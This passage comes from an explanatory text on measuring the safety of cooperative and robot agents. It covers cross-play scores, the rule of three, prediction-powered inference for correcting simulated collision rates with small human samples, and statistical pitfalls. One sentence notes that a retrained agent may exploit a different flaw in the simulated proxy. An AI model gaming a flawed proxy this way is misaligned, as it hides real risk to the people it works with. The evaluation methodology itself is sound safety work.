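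The researchers hypothesize that the agents trained with handicapped partners will beat all three alternatives. In cross-play, averaged over four families of simulated partners, these agents scored 250.8, slightly below the population-trained agents (251.7) but above the fictitious co-play agents (244.4) and the jointly trained agents (227.7). A test that confirmed the hypothesis would show that cross-play missed a real advantage, while one that matched the cross-play ranking would refute the hypothesis. Four methods are too few for a precise rank correlation, since two random orders of four have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical.

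The main outcome is the score, but a planned secondary analysis separates successful landings from crashes, which could make the study useful for safety. Each type of agent will fly 2,000 episodes with people. The transfer gap for each type would be its crash rate in those episodes minus its crash rate with simulated partners from the same starting positions.

That gap would apply to people with some practice, because participants complete 20 solo episodes before they meet an agent. These episodes are meant to give everyone a basic competence. The researchers will also recruit through one university, though they plan to compare age groups and levels of gaming experience.

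### When nothing goes wrong

A safe agent may finish a study without a single collision. If the true collision rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It works well when n is above 30. After 300 clean encounters, the collision rate could still be 1%, because a robot with that rate would complete 300 encounters without a collision about 5% of the time. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean encounters. A single collision raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 encounters.

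According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, the rule also applies to subgroups, but it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. If 40 of the 300 encounters involved people over 70, the limit for that group is 7.5%. The limit is the highest rate that the data can't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower.

Independence is hard to achieve when the same people meet the robot repeatedly. For rare human behavior, the number of people matters more than the number of encounters. Suppose 300 clean encounters came from ten people who each met the robot 30 times, and one in ten people in the population tends to step backward without looking. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten participants does this, in which case even 30,000 encounters with them might all be clean.

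### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Simulated encounters are cheap, so it is natural to ask whether thousands of them can make up for a shortage of people. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For collisions, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

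The first sum covers N simulated encounters, and f̃ⱼ is 1 if the proxy was hit and 0 otherwise. The second covers n matched pairs, where Yᵢ records whether the person was hit and fᵢ whether the proxy was hit in the same situation. The average of Yᵢ − fᵢ is an estimate of the transfer gap, so the method simply adds the measured gap to the simulated collision rate. The result is correct on average however bad the proxy is. Its standard error is

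√(σ²(Y − f)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in parentheses.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 simulated encounters and 400 matched pairs. The table gives invented results for two proxies, one whose collisions mostly happen in different situations from people's and one whose collisions mostly happen in the same situations.

| | Mostly different collisions | Mostly shared collisions |
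| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs where only the person was hit | 16 | 2 |
| Pairs where only the proxy was hit | 4 | 2 |
| Pairs where both were hit | 4 | 18 |
| Pairs where neither was hit | 376 | 378 |
| Collision rate in 10,000 simulated encounters | 2% | 5% |
| Estimated transfer gap | +3 points | 0 points |
| Corrected collision rate | 5% | 5% |
| Standard error of the corrected rate | 1.12 points | 0.55 points |
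| Standard error from the human data alone | 1.09 points | 1.09 points |

If the person and the proxy mostly collide in different encounters, Y − f is +1 in 16 pairs, −1 in 4 and 0 in the rest. Its average is 12/400 = 0.03 and its variance is 20/400 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The standard error is √(0.0491/400 + 0.0196/10,000) = 0.0112, or 1.12 points. The developer would get a slightly smaller standard error by ignoring the simulation and dividing the 20 real collisions by 400. Running a million simulated encounters would barely help, because nearly all of the error comes from the 20 pairs where the person and the proxy had different outcomes.

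When most collisions are shared, only four pairs disagree and the standard error is half as large. Getting the same precision from people alone would take about 1,600 encounters. The estimated gap is zero with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the true gap could still be about 1 point in either direction.

The proxy with mostly different collisions matched the human outcome in 380 of 400 pairs, or 95%, but a proxy that was never hit would have matched just as often. For rare events, a more revealing measure is the share of encounters injuring a person that also injured the proxy. That share was 4 of 20 for this proxy and 18 of 20 for the one with mostly shared collisions.

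### How much simulation can save

According to Song and colleagues, when the matched sample is small compared with the simulated one, the correction improves on the human data alone only if the variance of the prediction is less than twice its covariance with the real outcome. In the example with mostly different collisions, the variance is 0.0196 and twice the covariance is 0.018, so the condition narrowly fails.

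A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the predictions by a weight λ chosen to reduce the error. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight for the weak proxy is about 0.44, which lowers the standard error to 1.04 points. The paper describes the method as essentially never worse than using the human data alone, but it can be worse when the sample is very small, because the weight then has to be estimated from too little data. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the correlation between prediction and outcome must exceed 1/√(n − 2) for the predictions to help. With 12 people, that threshold is 0.32, so the weak proxy, whose correlation is 0.29, would make the estimate worse.

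Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turn this into a planning rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With plenty of simulation, a proxy whose correlation with the human outcome is ρ reduces the number of people needed by a fraction of about ρ². The weak proxy would reduce it by about 9% and the strong one by about 80%. For yes-or-no outcomes such as collisions, they show that this is close to the best any unbiased method can do with those predictions, so a developer who wants a larger reduction has to improve the proxy.

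To detect a transfer gap of size Δ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = σ²(Y − f) · (2.8/Δ)²

matched pairs. If the variance is 0.05, close to its value for the weak proxy, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 440 pairs and a gap of 1 point about 3,900. Most of the human studies in Overcooked were far too small to find a gap of 1 point.

Tests on physical robots suggest how many real trials simulation can save. Badithela and colleagues used 60 matched trials to evaluate how a robot policy trained to pick up a tomato handled other objects. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and simulation saved over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation saved over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05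 and simulation saved nothing. Much of the earlier correlation had evidently arisen because that position was hard both in simulation and on the real robot. These trials scored task success with no human partner, so simulation may well save fewer real trials when the aim is to measure collisions with people.

### Ways the correction can mislead

The most tempting mistake is to build the proxy from the same people who later serve as the matched sample. The proxy will fit those people unusually well, so the measured gap will be too small and its margin of error too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show with housing data that it makes confidence intervals miss the true value too often. One remedy is to divide the participants into groups and predict each group with a proxy fitted only to the other groups. Each person's encounters must all stay in one group.

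Repeated encounters with the same person also make the standard errors too small if the encounters are treated as independent. If 20 people each have 20 encounters, and the correlation between one person's outcomes is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 400 encounters carry about as much information as 138 independent ones, and a standard error of 1.1 points becomes 1.9. Simmons and colleagues avoid this problem in their cross-play results by resampling whole agents and partners instead of episodes. They note that treating episodes as independent would have made their intervals several times too narrow. Chen and colleagues leave clustered data to future work, so a developer can't apply their planning formulas directly to repeated encounters.

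The standard error is unreliable when events are very rare. Suppose 10,000 simulated encounters include ten collisions, a rate of 0.1%, and the 400 matched pairs include none on either side. Every Y − f is then zero, so the formula adds no uncertainty for the gap and gives a 95% interval of 0.04% to 0.16%. But by the rule of three, 400 encounters with people without a collision can't rule out a rate of 0.75%. In this case, the developer should report 0.75% as the upper limit. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any sample size as long as the scores have known bounds. These are safer but usually wider.

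Using the limited human encounters where they are most informative would help. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the next case to measure according to how uncertain the model's prediction is, then corrects for the uneven selection by dividing each prediction error by the probability of choosing that case. In the corridor, this would mean testing people mostly in situations where the proxy is sometimes hit. The danger is that people would rarely be tested in situations that the proxy wrongly treats as safe, and a collision there would get a very large weight. Wu and colleagues report that with few measurements, intervals for rare events can miss the true value far too often.

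Even a perfect correction applies only to the agent tested with people. If the developer retrains the agent with the same proxy, the new agent may exploit a different flaw in the proxy, so the developer can't just add the old gap to the new agent's simulated collision rate.

### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer gap | How much more often one agent has safety events with people than with the proxy | Whether both rates are too high, and whether the events happen in the same situations |
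| Gap by encounter number | Extra danger to beginners, and people learning or becoming careless | Changes that take longer than the study |
| Share of human collisions that the proxy also has | Whether simulation finds the situations that are dangerous for people | False alarms in simulation, unless counted separately |
| Rank correlation between agents | Whether simulation puts agents in the right order | How dangerous any of them is |
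| Mean maximum rank violation | Ordering mistakes between agents with very different real results | Errors that leave the order unchanged, and whether a mistake affects the top choice |
| Energy distance or User-Sim Index | Differences between the proxy's behavior and people's | Which differences cause accidents |
| Cross-play score | Failure with separately trained agents | Habits that all the agents share and people don't |
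| Unit tests and ZSC-Eval | Failure in chosen situations or with chosen kinds of partner | Anything the designers didn't think of |
| RIGID's frontier | Ordinary-looking movements that make a robot fail | How often people move that way |
| Rule of three | The highest rate that a clean record can't rule out | Kinds of people who weren't in the sample |
| Prediction-powered estimate | The collision rate with people, more precisely if the proxy is good | Very rare events, and people unlike the participants |
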